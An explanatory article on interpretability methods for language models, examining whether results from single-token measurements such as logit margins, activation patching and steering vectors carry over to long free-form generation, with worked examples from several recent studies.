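# Whether interpretability findings from single-token answers hold in free-form generation

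## How a model chooses tokens and how its internals are measured

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In a common experiment on language models, the networks behind chat assistants, researchers change something inside the model and record how its answer changes. Because long answers are hard to score, researchers often have the model reply with a single symbol, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and measure only that. In ordinary use, models write hundreds or thousands of words, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. It is therefore an open question whether any given result from single-symbol answers holds when the model writes at length.

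### From logits to text

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The network compresses the preceding text into one vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector.

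A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵥ is the logit of token v, then

P(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so one logit means little by itself. The gap between two logits does mean something: it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. That gap is the margin, or logit difference, and a large share of single-token experiments report it. If the token "A" has a logit of 12 and "B" a logit of 10, the margin is 2 and "A" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "B", whatever the other logits are.

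The softmax gives a probability distribution over tokens, and a separate rule picks one token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token. A setting called temperature, T, changes the distribution before the draw by dividing every logit by T. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the margin to 4 and makes "A" about 55 times as probable as "B", while a temperature of 2 halves the margin to 1 and lowers the ratio to about 2.7. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Chat systems usually also discard the least probable tokens before drawing, for instance by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 or 0.95.

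Whichever rule picks the token, the system appends it to the input and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. With sampling as the rule, this loop is autoregressive sampling. It gives every possible text a definite probability. For a prompt x and a continuation of n tokens,

P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

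Sampling at a temperature of 1, without excluding any tokens, produces whole texts with exactly these probabilities. Greedy decoding maximises each factor in turn, which doesn't necessarily maximise the product, and it can return a text that sampling would almost never produce. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.5 at each of ten steps, sampling produces the greedy text about once in a thousand attempts. Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already chosen, so changing an early token changes the distributions that follow it.

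### Looking inside the model

Nearly all the models in these experiments are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of four models in Raj's (2026) steering study *How Far Can You Steer?*, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms what has accumulated at the current position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), expresses the stream at any depth as the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the vector at the final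 position yields the logits for the next token. Because attention heads read from earlier positions, changing the stream at one token can affect much later tokens.

A model's activations are the values that these vectors and components take on a particular input. Three tools for studying them come up often.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is about pain or pleasure. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it, because activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues point out.

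Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures the change in the output. The measure must be a single number, often the margin between two answer tokens. If the swap changes the margin, the model was using something in that activation to produce its answer.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. If h is the original activation, v the steering vector and α its strength, the altered activation is h + αv. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), v is the average difference in activations between paired examples that do and do not show the behaviour. If adding v reliably shifts behaviour, that is evidence of causal influence, but weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works, because the added vector may act through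 a pathway that the model does not normally rely on.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) found that a probe could detect information many layers before the point where steering had the strongest effect they found on the model's answer. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it a game in which it had to pick 1, 2 or 3 to earn points, with one of the numbers described as bringing pain or pleasure. Linear probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly in the first two layers. This result is less impressive than it sounds because a classifier given only the prompt's words and word pairs also did well, and Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the same prompts they used to fit them. Steering by adding the pain–pleasure direction moved the margin between "2" and "3" most strongly at the attention output of layer 14, in a search that covered the first 16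 of 42 layers.

### Three ways to measure one answer

Suppose a user says they are fairly sure that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, which is false, and asks whether they are right. A researcher has a steering vector meant to increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and wants to know whether it works on this question.

**Scoring two answer tokens.** The researcher adds two options to the prompt, (A) for yes and (B) for no, and asks for a letter. A single run of the model gives the logits at the last position of the prompt. The steering vector's effect is the change it causes in the margin, which is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Many studies convert the margin into a probability by treating the two answers as the only possible tokens. Raj scores behaviour this way, and Bianco and Shiller report this two-token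 probability for "2" against "3" alongside the probability of "2" in the full vocabulary.

The two figures can be far apart. If "A" has a logit of 12 and "B" a logit of 10, as before, "A" gets 88% of the probability when only the two letters are counted. If "That", which would open an ordinary sentence, has a logit of 15, including it lowers the probability of "A" to less than 5%. When sampling, the model would then nearly always start a sentence instead of naming a letter.

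**Scoring a supplied sentence.** The researcher writes a reply, such as "Yes, you can see it clearly from there", and feeds it to the model together with the question. At each position, the researcher looks up the probability that the model gave to the next token of the reply, and the product formula combines these into a probability for the whole sentence. The researcher scores a rival reply, such as "No, the wall is much too narrow", in the same way. Giving the model supplied tokens in place of the ones it would have chosen is called teacher forcing. The term comes from training, where the model predicts each token from the true text before it and never from its own earlier output (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*).

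This measure favors shorter replies. Eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 each multiply to about 0.004, and sixteen tokens with a probability of 0.6 each to about 0.0003, so the longer reply scores lower even though each of its tokens is more probable. One remedy is to average the log-probability per token, as Raj does for HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model ranks possible endings to a description. Both scores cover many tokens, none of which the model selected.

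In free-form generation, the researcher sends the question without answer options, and the model writes until it stops. A classifier, often another language model called a judge model, then determines whether the reply agrees with the user. It has to consider the whole reply, because a reply might open with "That's a popular idea" and go on to correct the idea. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a study of how to choose steering settings, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge because open-ended text has no correct answer token to check.

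Building a steering vector from such text also requires deciding which tokens' activations to use, which isn't necessary with multiple choice. *Sweep Less, Steer More* considers the position just before the response begins, the last token of the response, and an average over all the response's tokens.

The decoding rule also affects the comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added a steering vector at every token position while the model wrote, and used greedy decoding so that any difference between two outputs came from the steering strength. Under sampling, two runs of an unaltered model can differ, so researchers need several answers per question to tell an effect from chance.

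### On-policy and off-policy text

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers also use the term for language models, whose actions are the tokens they produce. On-policy text is text that the model produced, or plausibly would produce, in the given context, and any other text is off-policy. If the unaltered model nearly always corrects the user about the Great Wall, then a correction it wrote is on-policy, and the researcher's "Yes, you can see it clearly from there" is off-policy. The model still assigns that sentence some probability, and a researcher can study what the model would write after it, but the model would seldom get into that situation by itself.

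Teacher forcing often uses off-policy text, but it does not have to. A researcher can save an answer that the model wrote, feed it back, and score it token by token, in which case the supplied tokens are on-policy. Whether text is on-policy also depends on the version of the model. Under a strong sycophancy vector, the steered model may write the agreeing sentence itself, while the correction saved from the unaltered model is now off-policy.

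The distinction also affects how researchers build their examples. For open-ended answers, *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses the model's complete responses as examples, both of a behaviour and of its absence. The alternative, having an outside model edit one response into two contrasting versions, suited the behaviours in that study poorly.

### What counts as transfer

A result can hold on new questions but fail in a new format. Raj used two-token scores to choose a layer and strength for each steering vector, limiting how much the vector could harm performance on other tests, and then kept both settings fixed. On new questions in the same format, the effects were close to those from the selection stage (rank correlation 0.945), but they transferred unevenly to free-form answers.

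The question is about that second step. A forced-choice test counts only a few fixed answer tokens. A finding from such a test transfers to free-form generation if the same internal direction, component or change has the claimed effect when the model chooses its own tokens.

"The same" means that researchers fix the intervention's direction, place and strength before they try it on written answers. If they retune the strength on those answers and it then works, they have learned that some setting works, which is useful but is a different result. "The claimed effect" means the specific change that was claimed. A sycophancy vector, for example, has to make written answers agree more often with mistaken users, and garbled answers do not count as success. The last condition excludes teacher forcing, however long the supplied text. A linear probe changes nothing in the model, so the test for a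 probe is whether it still predicts the property accurately from activations that arise while the model is writing.

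## What a single-token experiment holds fixed

Measuring a single token is useful because two written answers can differ in many ways unrelated to the question under study. A choice between two fixed tokens removes most of those differences.

In the influential *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. They built the sentences from 15 templates, using names one token long, and measured the margin between the right name and the wrong one. By replacing activations and tracking how the margin changed, they traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off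 the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because a one-token answer is easy to score and the names, places and sentence patterns vary in controlled ways.

### Confounds that drop out

If GPT-2 continued the sentence freely, it might write "Mary", "his sister Mary" or "the girl behind the counter". An intervention that changed only the model's style could change how often it used each phrase, and a researcher might mistake that for a change in how the model determines who gets the drink. With two fixed tokens, the candidate answers have the same length and wording in every trial.

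A single-token experiment also removes sampling noise. One run gives the model's probabilities for a prompt exactly, apart from rounding, while sampled answers only estimate them. If a model picks an option half the time, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A researcher would need about 1,500 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%.

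Written answers also need a person or a judge model to classify them, whereas a logit can be read off directly. If a judge mislabels 10% of the answers of each kind, a true shift of 20 percentage points looks like a shift of 16. These errors are harder to correct for when the intervention itself makes answers harder to classify, for instance by making them ramble.

Activation patching also requires each position in one prompt to have a counterpart in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise choosing two similar prompts that differ in one key respect. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the kind of fact requested, so a patch between them finds components that handle the landmark. In the indirect-object task, researchers can swap one name for another without shifting the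 later words because each name is one token. Two freely written answers usually stop lining up soon after they first differ, so the 40th token of one has no particular relation to the 40th of the other.

It can also be unclear where in a written answer the model chooses a name. It might do so before the first word, mid-sentence, or only after discussing both people. If the answer has to be the next token, anything that influences it must reach the last position of the prompt by the final layer.

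Using the margin between the "Mary" and "John" logits instead of a single logit removes another source of variation. Evidence that the next word is a name tends to raise both logits, and any equal increase cancels out in the subtraction.

### One run per test, and a gradient

The design also takes little compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. That is manageable when each test needs one run, but much less so when a test needs dozens of sampled answers, each hundreds of tokens long.

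The margin is also differentiable, meaning that calculus gives the rate at which it changes as an activation changes. The choice of a token is not differentiable in any useful way, because a tiny change in the logits usually leaves the greedy token as it was. With a differentiable score, researchers can estimate the effects of thousands of patches at once. *Conversations* (2025) describes the procedure, attribution patching, for pairs of prompts with one-token completions. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradient of the margin with respect to every activation. Then

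estimated change in margin = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient,

where the corrupted prompt is a copy of the clean one with key details swapped. This is a straight-line approximation, so it works best for small changes.

Even when an experiment scores only one token, the choice of score can affect the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two scores for patches to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. Probability put more emphasis than the logit difference on the last token of the subject's name. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio measuring this emphasis was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. With another, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference.

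### Pain, pleasure and a choice of digit

Bianco and Shiller gave Gemma-2-9B-it a game from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The model picks a number from 1 to 3 and scores that many points, and the prompt sets the goal of maximising points. Choosing 3 also brings a moment of pain in one version, while choosing 2 brings a moment of pleasure in the other. The prompt gives the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. It ends with an instruction to answer with only a single digit.

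Keeling and colleagues studied only behaviour. They ran each prompt 50 times on nine models, at temperature 1 with no length limit. Software sorted the replies that contained one digit, and the researchers read the rest, in which the model discussed the options before choosing one or refusing to play. Four of the nine models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) chose a lower-scoring option in most answers once the pain or pleasure passed some intensity, in at least one version of the game.

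Bianco and Shiller wanted to find the computation behind such choices. They first screened Gemma in much the same way, with 50 samples per intensity and up to 64 tokens per reply. They analysed only replies with a single unambiguous digit, which excluded just 6 of 1,850. Gemma chose 3 every time when no pain or pleasure was involved, but chose 2 in about 99% of the usable replies when pain was attached to 3. Even the mildest pain was enough to cause this switch, so it was avoidance more than a trade-off.

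For the internal experiments, they measured the margin between "2" and "3" at the last position of the prompt. Gemma's vocabulary has several tokens for the same digit, for example with a space or a line break in front, so they combined them into one pooled logit:

pooled logit = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ),

where the sum runs over the tokens for that digit. This is equivalent to adding up the tokens' probabilities before comparing the digits. Two versions of "2" with logits of 10 each, for instance, pool to about 10.7.

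Bianco and Shiller scored their pain–pleasure probes by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes reached 1. Their classifier that saw only word counts scored 0.259, so they reversed its predictions and reported about 0.741. This baseline looks too low. Every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt the word "pleasure", so word counts alone should give a perfect score. The gap between 0.741 and 1 is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the wording.

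Other probes predicted the stated intensity. At the last position, the best probes for the numerical scale used attention outputs and explained 80% of the variance for pain and 83% for pleasure. The pain–pleasure direction correlated most strongly with the digits' logits one position earlier, at about 0.985 in layers 12 and 13, compared with at most 0.861 at the last position. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the model may compare the options as it reads the end of the list "1, 2, or 3". If so, the single-token format fixes where the model gives its answer, but the model can work out that answer earlier.

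To steer the model, they added the pain–pleasure direction, scaled to length one, at doses from −200 to 200, with positive doses pushing towards pleasure. Doses between −2 and 2 had almost no effect. The table gives the effect of the largest doses on the residual stream after each of six layers. Without steering, the margin was 1.25 in favour of "2".

| Layer | Change in margin at +200 | Change in margin at −200 |
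|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.13 | −1.50 |
| 11 | +0.81 | −1.31 |
| 12 | +0.63 | −0.88 |
| 13 | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| 14 | +1.19 | −1.03 |
| 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |

At layer 13 the effect was reversed, which is some evidence against the idea that the direction means the same thing throughout the model. Steering the attention output of layer 14 gave larger shifts, of +2.00 and −2.19. As a check on the method, Bianco and Shiller also steered at layer 15 with the difference between the output vectors for "2" and "3", a direction that favours "2" by construction. That moved the margin by about +50 and −59, so the pain–pleasure direction was roughly 40 to 50 times weaker at the same doses.

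Patching and ablation gave little sign that the model depends on these sites. Replacing the whole activation after layer 15 at the last position with the average pain or pleasure activation left the margin at exactly 1.25, possibly because the 26 later layers could still get this information from earlier positions, which the patch didn't touch. Removing only the component along the pain–pleasure direction lowered the margin to 1.125. At the attention output of layer 14, setting all 16 heads to their pleasure averages instead of their pain averages changed the margin by 0.19, while doing this to a single head changed it by 0.06 or not at all. Bianco and Shiller infer that the computation is spread over many heads. But they used few prompts and give no confidence intervals, and changes this small could be noise.

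The margin also doesn't match the screening results. At a margin of 1.25, a model choosing between "2" and "3" at a temperature of 1 should choose "3" about 22% of the time. In the screening, Gemma never chose 3 in 498 usable replies to the numerical pain prompts. Averaging over prompts with very different margins or a difference in prompt format between the two experiments could explain the gap.

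### What a shift in the margin means

If m is the margin of "2" over "3", the probability of "2" with only those two tokens counted is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Suppose steering moves the margin from −4 to −2. The pair-normalised probability of "2" rises from 1.8% to 11.9%, but under greedy decoding the model still answers "3". That answer changes only when the margin passes zero, and at +1 the probability of "2" is 73%. At −2, a study that reports the margin would show a clear effect, one that reports greedy answers would show none, and one that samples answers would find "2" about 12 times in every hundred, up from 2.

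In Gemma, the largest positive dose after layer 15 raised the average margin from 1.25 to 2.19, while the largest negative dose lowered it to −0.31, reversing the average preference. The margins of 1.25, 2.19 and −0.31 correspond to pair-normalised probabilities of 78%, 90% and 42%. Even so, Bianco and Shiller caution that shifts in the margin "need not imply robust choice flips under varied decoding or more open-ended generation".

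The pair-normalised figure can also rise while the model becomes less likely to give the answer. Suppose "2" has a logit of 10, "3" has 12, and "I", which might open a refusal, has 15. Steering raises "2" to 13 and "I" to 20 and leaves "3" at 12. The margin of "2" over "3" goes from −2 to +1, so the pair-normalised probability of "2" rises from 12% to 73%. Its probability over the full vocabulary falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, because "I" takes nearly all the probability.

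Something similar but less dramatic happened in Gemma. When Bianco and Shiller steered after layer 15, the correlation with dose was 0.938 for the pair-normalised probability of "2" but only 0.198 for its full-vocabulary probability. When they steered a single head in layer 14, the correlations were 0.877 and −0.228. They conclude that the pair-normalised score isolates the decision better. It does for comparing two options, but it doesn't measure whether the model would answer with either digit. The correlations are based on 38 data points for 19 doses, apparently two per dose.

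In the indirect-object task, GPT-2's average margin of 3.56 would give the right name a probability of 97% if only the two names counted, and the right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. But across the full vocabulary, the right name's average probability was 49%. Keeling and colleagues recorded a more extreme case: in all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure, Claude 3 Opus refused to play. A margin between "2" and "3" could not have revealed those refusals. The opening token can also be a misleading sign of the text that follows it.

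### Wording, unnatural activations and dormant pathways

Limiting the answer to one token doesn't control for the wording of the prompt. In screening, Gemma gave up a point for pleasure in 486 of 497 usable replies when the prompt gave the intensity as a number, but in only 1 of 400 when it used a phrase. The game also always assigns pleasure to 2 and pain to 3, so researchers can't distinguish a response to pleasure from a preference for the token "2" unless they reassign the labels. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results apply only to the prompts tested.

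Interventions can also put a model into states that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In real models, they found that three common intervention methods produced activations outside the natural range. Some of these activations are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which can produce the expected answer and so seem to confirm a false explanation.

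Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, worked out how that can happen when researchers patch only along one direction. If a and b are the activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length one, patching from a into b gives

b + (a·v − b·v)v.

The patch can work only if a and b differ along v and moving along v affects the output. But v can combine two unrelated parts: a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but has no influence on later layers, and a dormant part, which could influence them but stays nearly constant on ordinary inputs. The patch then uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

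Their toy example has three hidden units, A, B and C. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2B + C, which equals x. Normally only C affects the output, because the output doesn't use A and B is always zero. With an input of 1, the values are 1, 0 and 1. Patching from an input of 5 along the direction that mixes A and B equally changes them to 3, 2 and 1, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A correct patch would give the same output, but this one leaves C, the unit that normally carries the input to the output, unchanged.

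Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the indirect-object task. They searched a feed-forward block of GPT-2 small for information about the order of the names, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction for its effect on the answer. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the margin between the names, whereas patching the entire block raised the margin by 8%. Dropping the disconnected part of the direction cut its effect to 13.5%. A direction from the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same check. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because information can reach later layers only through it, and testing a direction by more than its effect on the answer.

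Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. They argue that ordinary activations often vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so finding such a component in v isn't evidence that the explanation is false. They also note that the patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The margin can be misleading here because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the margin without changing any answers.

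They also argue that the check would reject a correct direction. In the toy network, patching along C alone gives 5, as it should, but the output falls to 1.8 when they drop the disconnected part of C. It falls only because they leave the remaining part at its shortened length. When that part is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The remaining part of the misleading A–B direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the toy network can't show whether the check works.

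The newest evidence on how often this happens in practice comes from Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which interventions relied on them. The tasks were again choices between two tokens, such as "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". When they optimised directions with DAS on this pronoun task, 81–100% of the successes worked mainly through the planted pathways, for the three types of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Distance from natural activations at the patched site did not help identify these cases. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than the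 genuine ones were.

The same researchers found much less cause for concern in unmodified models. They restricted later neurons to their normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on unusual activity. The exception was a version of DAS that they barred from using the most obvious directions. When they excluded only a few, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B failed the test. These results support Wu and colleagues on ordinary patches, but the test mainly detects individual neurons leaving their normal range. It caught 80–94% of the cases in which a planted pathway caused this, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

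## Why an effect on one token may grow, fade or reverse over a long text

Suppose an experiment avoids all of these problems and correctly shows that a steering vector raises one token's margin over another by 2. The effect over the next 500 tokens still depends on whether the model picks a different token and whether the text that follows reinforces the change or undoes it, and the experiment measured neither.

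### Feedback through chosen tokens

When steering changes a chosen token, every later prediction has a different context. In the Great Wall example, steering might make the model open with "Yes" instead of "That's". Most natural continuations of "Yes" agree with the user, so a modest change in one margin can turn a correction into a paragraph of agreement. If steering only replaces one noncommittal opening with another, the effect may disappear by the second sentence.

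A small effect at each step is also likely to change a long text somewhere. If steering has a 1% chance of changing the chosen token at each step, 63% of texts contain at least one changed token after 100 steps, and more than 99% do after 500. Many of these changes only swap one wording for another, so two texts can differ in nearly every word and still give the same answer.

The context can also limit the effect of further steering. Once the reply contains "Yes, you can see it clearly", the model is already very likely to continue agreeing, so a vector that adds 2 to the margin can raise that probability only slightly.

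### One-time and repeated steering

At each position in a text, every attention head in a transformer computes a key and a value from the residual stream. Later positions use the key to determine how much to attend to that position, and the value is the information they get from it. Earlier keys and values don't change as the text gets longer, so software caches them instead of reprocessing the whole text for each new token. If a steering vector altered them, they stay altered after the researcher stops adding the vector.

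A one-time intervention can affect later text through the cached keys and values and through the tokens the model chose while the steering vector was active. Repeated steering also acts directly on each new token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that this can amplify the effect from step to step and make it unstable, and proposes editing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt. For multi-step reasoning, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) proposes steering that starts strong and weakens as the model writes.

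Brief steering can have lasting effects. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering throughout with steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, the short interventions often kept much of the behavioural effect and lowered scores on other tests less. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse a request for drug synthesis steps without further steering. Brief steering also influenced whether the model boxed its final answer to a maths problem after a stretch of reasoning.

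These results don't show that the same vector has the same effect when applied once as when applied throughout, because Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration. They also worked out how much stronger a single intervention has to be to imitate a repeated one. For one attention head, adding a vector at strength λ to many positions is roughly equivalent to adding it to a single position at strength

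β = λ × (total attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on the single position).

If the head gives 80% of its attention to the steered positions and 4% to the last prompt token, a strength of 0.1 at all the steered positions corresponds to a strength of 2 at the last prompt token alone. The match is exact only if the vector leaves the attention weights unchanged. It also covers only the current step and doesn't account for tokens the model would have chosen differently along the way.

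Zhu and Zhu leave open whether a lasting internal state or the written tokens carry the effect forward. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested a related question across the network's layers by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, leaving in place any other changes the vector had caused. In all 14 cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at block 22 or later in Qwen and block 18 or later in Llama. The models didn't quickly convert the vector into something that could produce the effect without it. This is some evidence against a self-sustaining internal state, but it doesn't rule one out across tokens, since later positions can still read altered keys and values.

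### Traits with no deciding token

A model can refuse in its first word, but the formality of a letter depends on many word choices. Suppose a letter contains 40 choices between a formal and an informal wording, each with even odds. If steering adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the formal wording at every choice, its probability rises from 50% to 62%. If the choices are independent, the share of letters with more than 20 formal wordings rises from 44% to about 92%. A modest effect on each choice can therefore produce a large effect on whole letters. Conversely, a vector can strongly change the answer to "Is this letter formal, (A) yes or (B) no?" without affecting the model's choice of words when it writes a letter.

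It isn't obvious where to intervene on a trait like tense. English marks it on verbs, so a text expresses it repeatedly. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) compared several options, including steering the verbs in the prompt, the token just before a generated verb, the first generated verb and all generated verbs. Text quality usually fell only slightly, but in one open-ended task it collapsed when the intervention in Qwen-7B targeted aspect (the difference between "it snowed" and "it was snowing").

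The relevant choice can also come long after the position that an experiment scores. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered models that write out their reasoning with a direction meant to make them double-check less. A model can start a check at any paragraph break, so Vitenko added the direction at every break after the first 256 tokens. On a test of school maths problems, this shortened the output of Qwen3-1.7B by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Lowering the score of words like "Wait" would not be an adequate substitute, because when Vitenko banned such words in one example, the model did its checking in Chinese.

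### Correction while steering continues

A steered model may also detect an error in its own text and correct it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B simple requests for explanations while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When asked how to calculate probability while steered towards body positions, the model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

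The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of steered answers. In 3.8% of all steered answers it restarted and improved, according to a judge model, compared with less than 1% for each of four smaller models. Without steering, it never restarted in 7,892 answers. These figures exclude corrections the model did not announce.

McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the written text alone was enough to cause a restart. They took the beginnings of steered answers in which the model had later corrected itself and gave them to the unsteered model to continue. This removed the steering and the altered cache, leaving only the words. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. So steering can produce text that triggers a correction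 while making the correction less likely and less successful.

Recent on-topic text also helps the model stay on topic after it corrects itself. With steering still on, the relevance score was 8.7 when the model started from scratch, 30.4 when it continued a supplied on-topic passage, and 54.5 for the text after its own corrections. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. It may explain more, because they counted an episode only if the correction improved the answer, which selected the corrected texts partly for quality. They did not select the continuations of supplied passages this way.

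### A two-state example

A simple model shows how much these possibilities matter. Suppose every sentence is in either the model's ordinary style or a switched style, and the text starts in the ordinary one. Each ordinary sentence has a chance p of being followed by a switched one, and each switched sentence has a chance r of being followed by an ordinary one. Steering raises p from 1% to 5%. The share of texts in the switched style after n sentences is

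sₙ = s* + (s₀ − s*)(1 − p − r)ⁿ, where s* = p / (p + r).

Here s₀ is the share at the start and s* the share in the long run.

| Sentences | No returns: steered | No returns: unsteered | 20% return rate: steered | 20% return rate: unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 19% | 4% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 20% | 4.8% |

If the model never switches back, a difference of 4 percentage points in the first sentence grows to 54 points after 40 sentences, which is about where it peaks. By 200 sentences it has fallen to 13 points, because most unsteered texts have switched too. A single-token result would greatly understate the effect on a text of 40 sentences, and no single correction factor would work for every length.

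With a 20% chance of returning, the shares settle at 20% and 4.8%. The difference still grows with the length of the text, but only to about 15 points, and it changes little after ten sentences. At the 5% rate, the gap between texts that began in the switched style and those that began in the ordinary style shrinks to 75% of its previous size with each sentence, so about 6% of it remains after ten. An experiment that changed only the opening would therefore be weak evidence about the end of a long answer.

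If the researcher steers only the first sentence and the model never switches back, the initial 4-point difference is still 2.7 points after 40 sentences. With the 20% return rate, it falls below half a point within ten sentences of the steered one.

The effect can reverse if steering also changes the return rate. Suppose the unsteered model switches 1% of the time and returns 2% of the time, while the steered model switches 5% of the time and returns 20% of the time, perhaps because its switched sentences are more jarring. At first, the steered model has a larger share of switched texts, but after about 30 sentences the unsteered model does. In the long run the shares are 20% with steering and 33% without, so an experiment on the first sentence would give the wrong direction for the long-run effect.

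Real text has more than two states, and the rates of switching between them may change as the text goes on. For example, a model may be less likely to change style after writing ten sentences in that style than after writing one.

### Exposure bias and self-recovery

Language models are trained to predict each token from supplied text, which is called teacher forcing, but in ordinary use they continue text they have written themselves. Researchers have long debated whether this mismatch causes exposure bias, in which one mistake creates an unfamiliar context that leads to more mistakes. Many interpretability experiments have the same mismatch, because researchers often find directions and circuits on supplied text and want to apply them to text the model writes.

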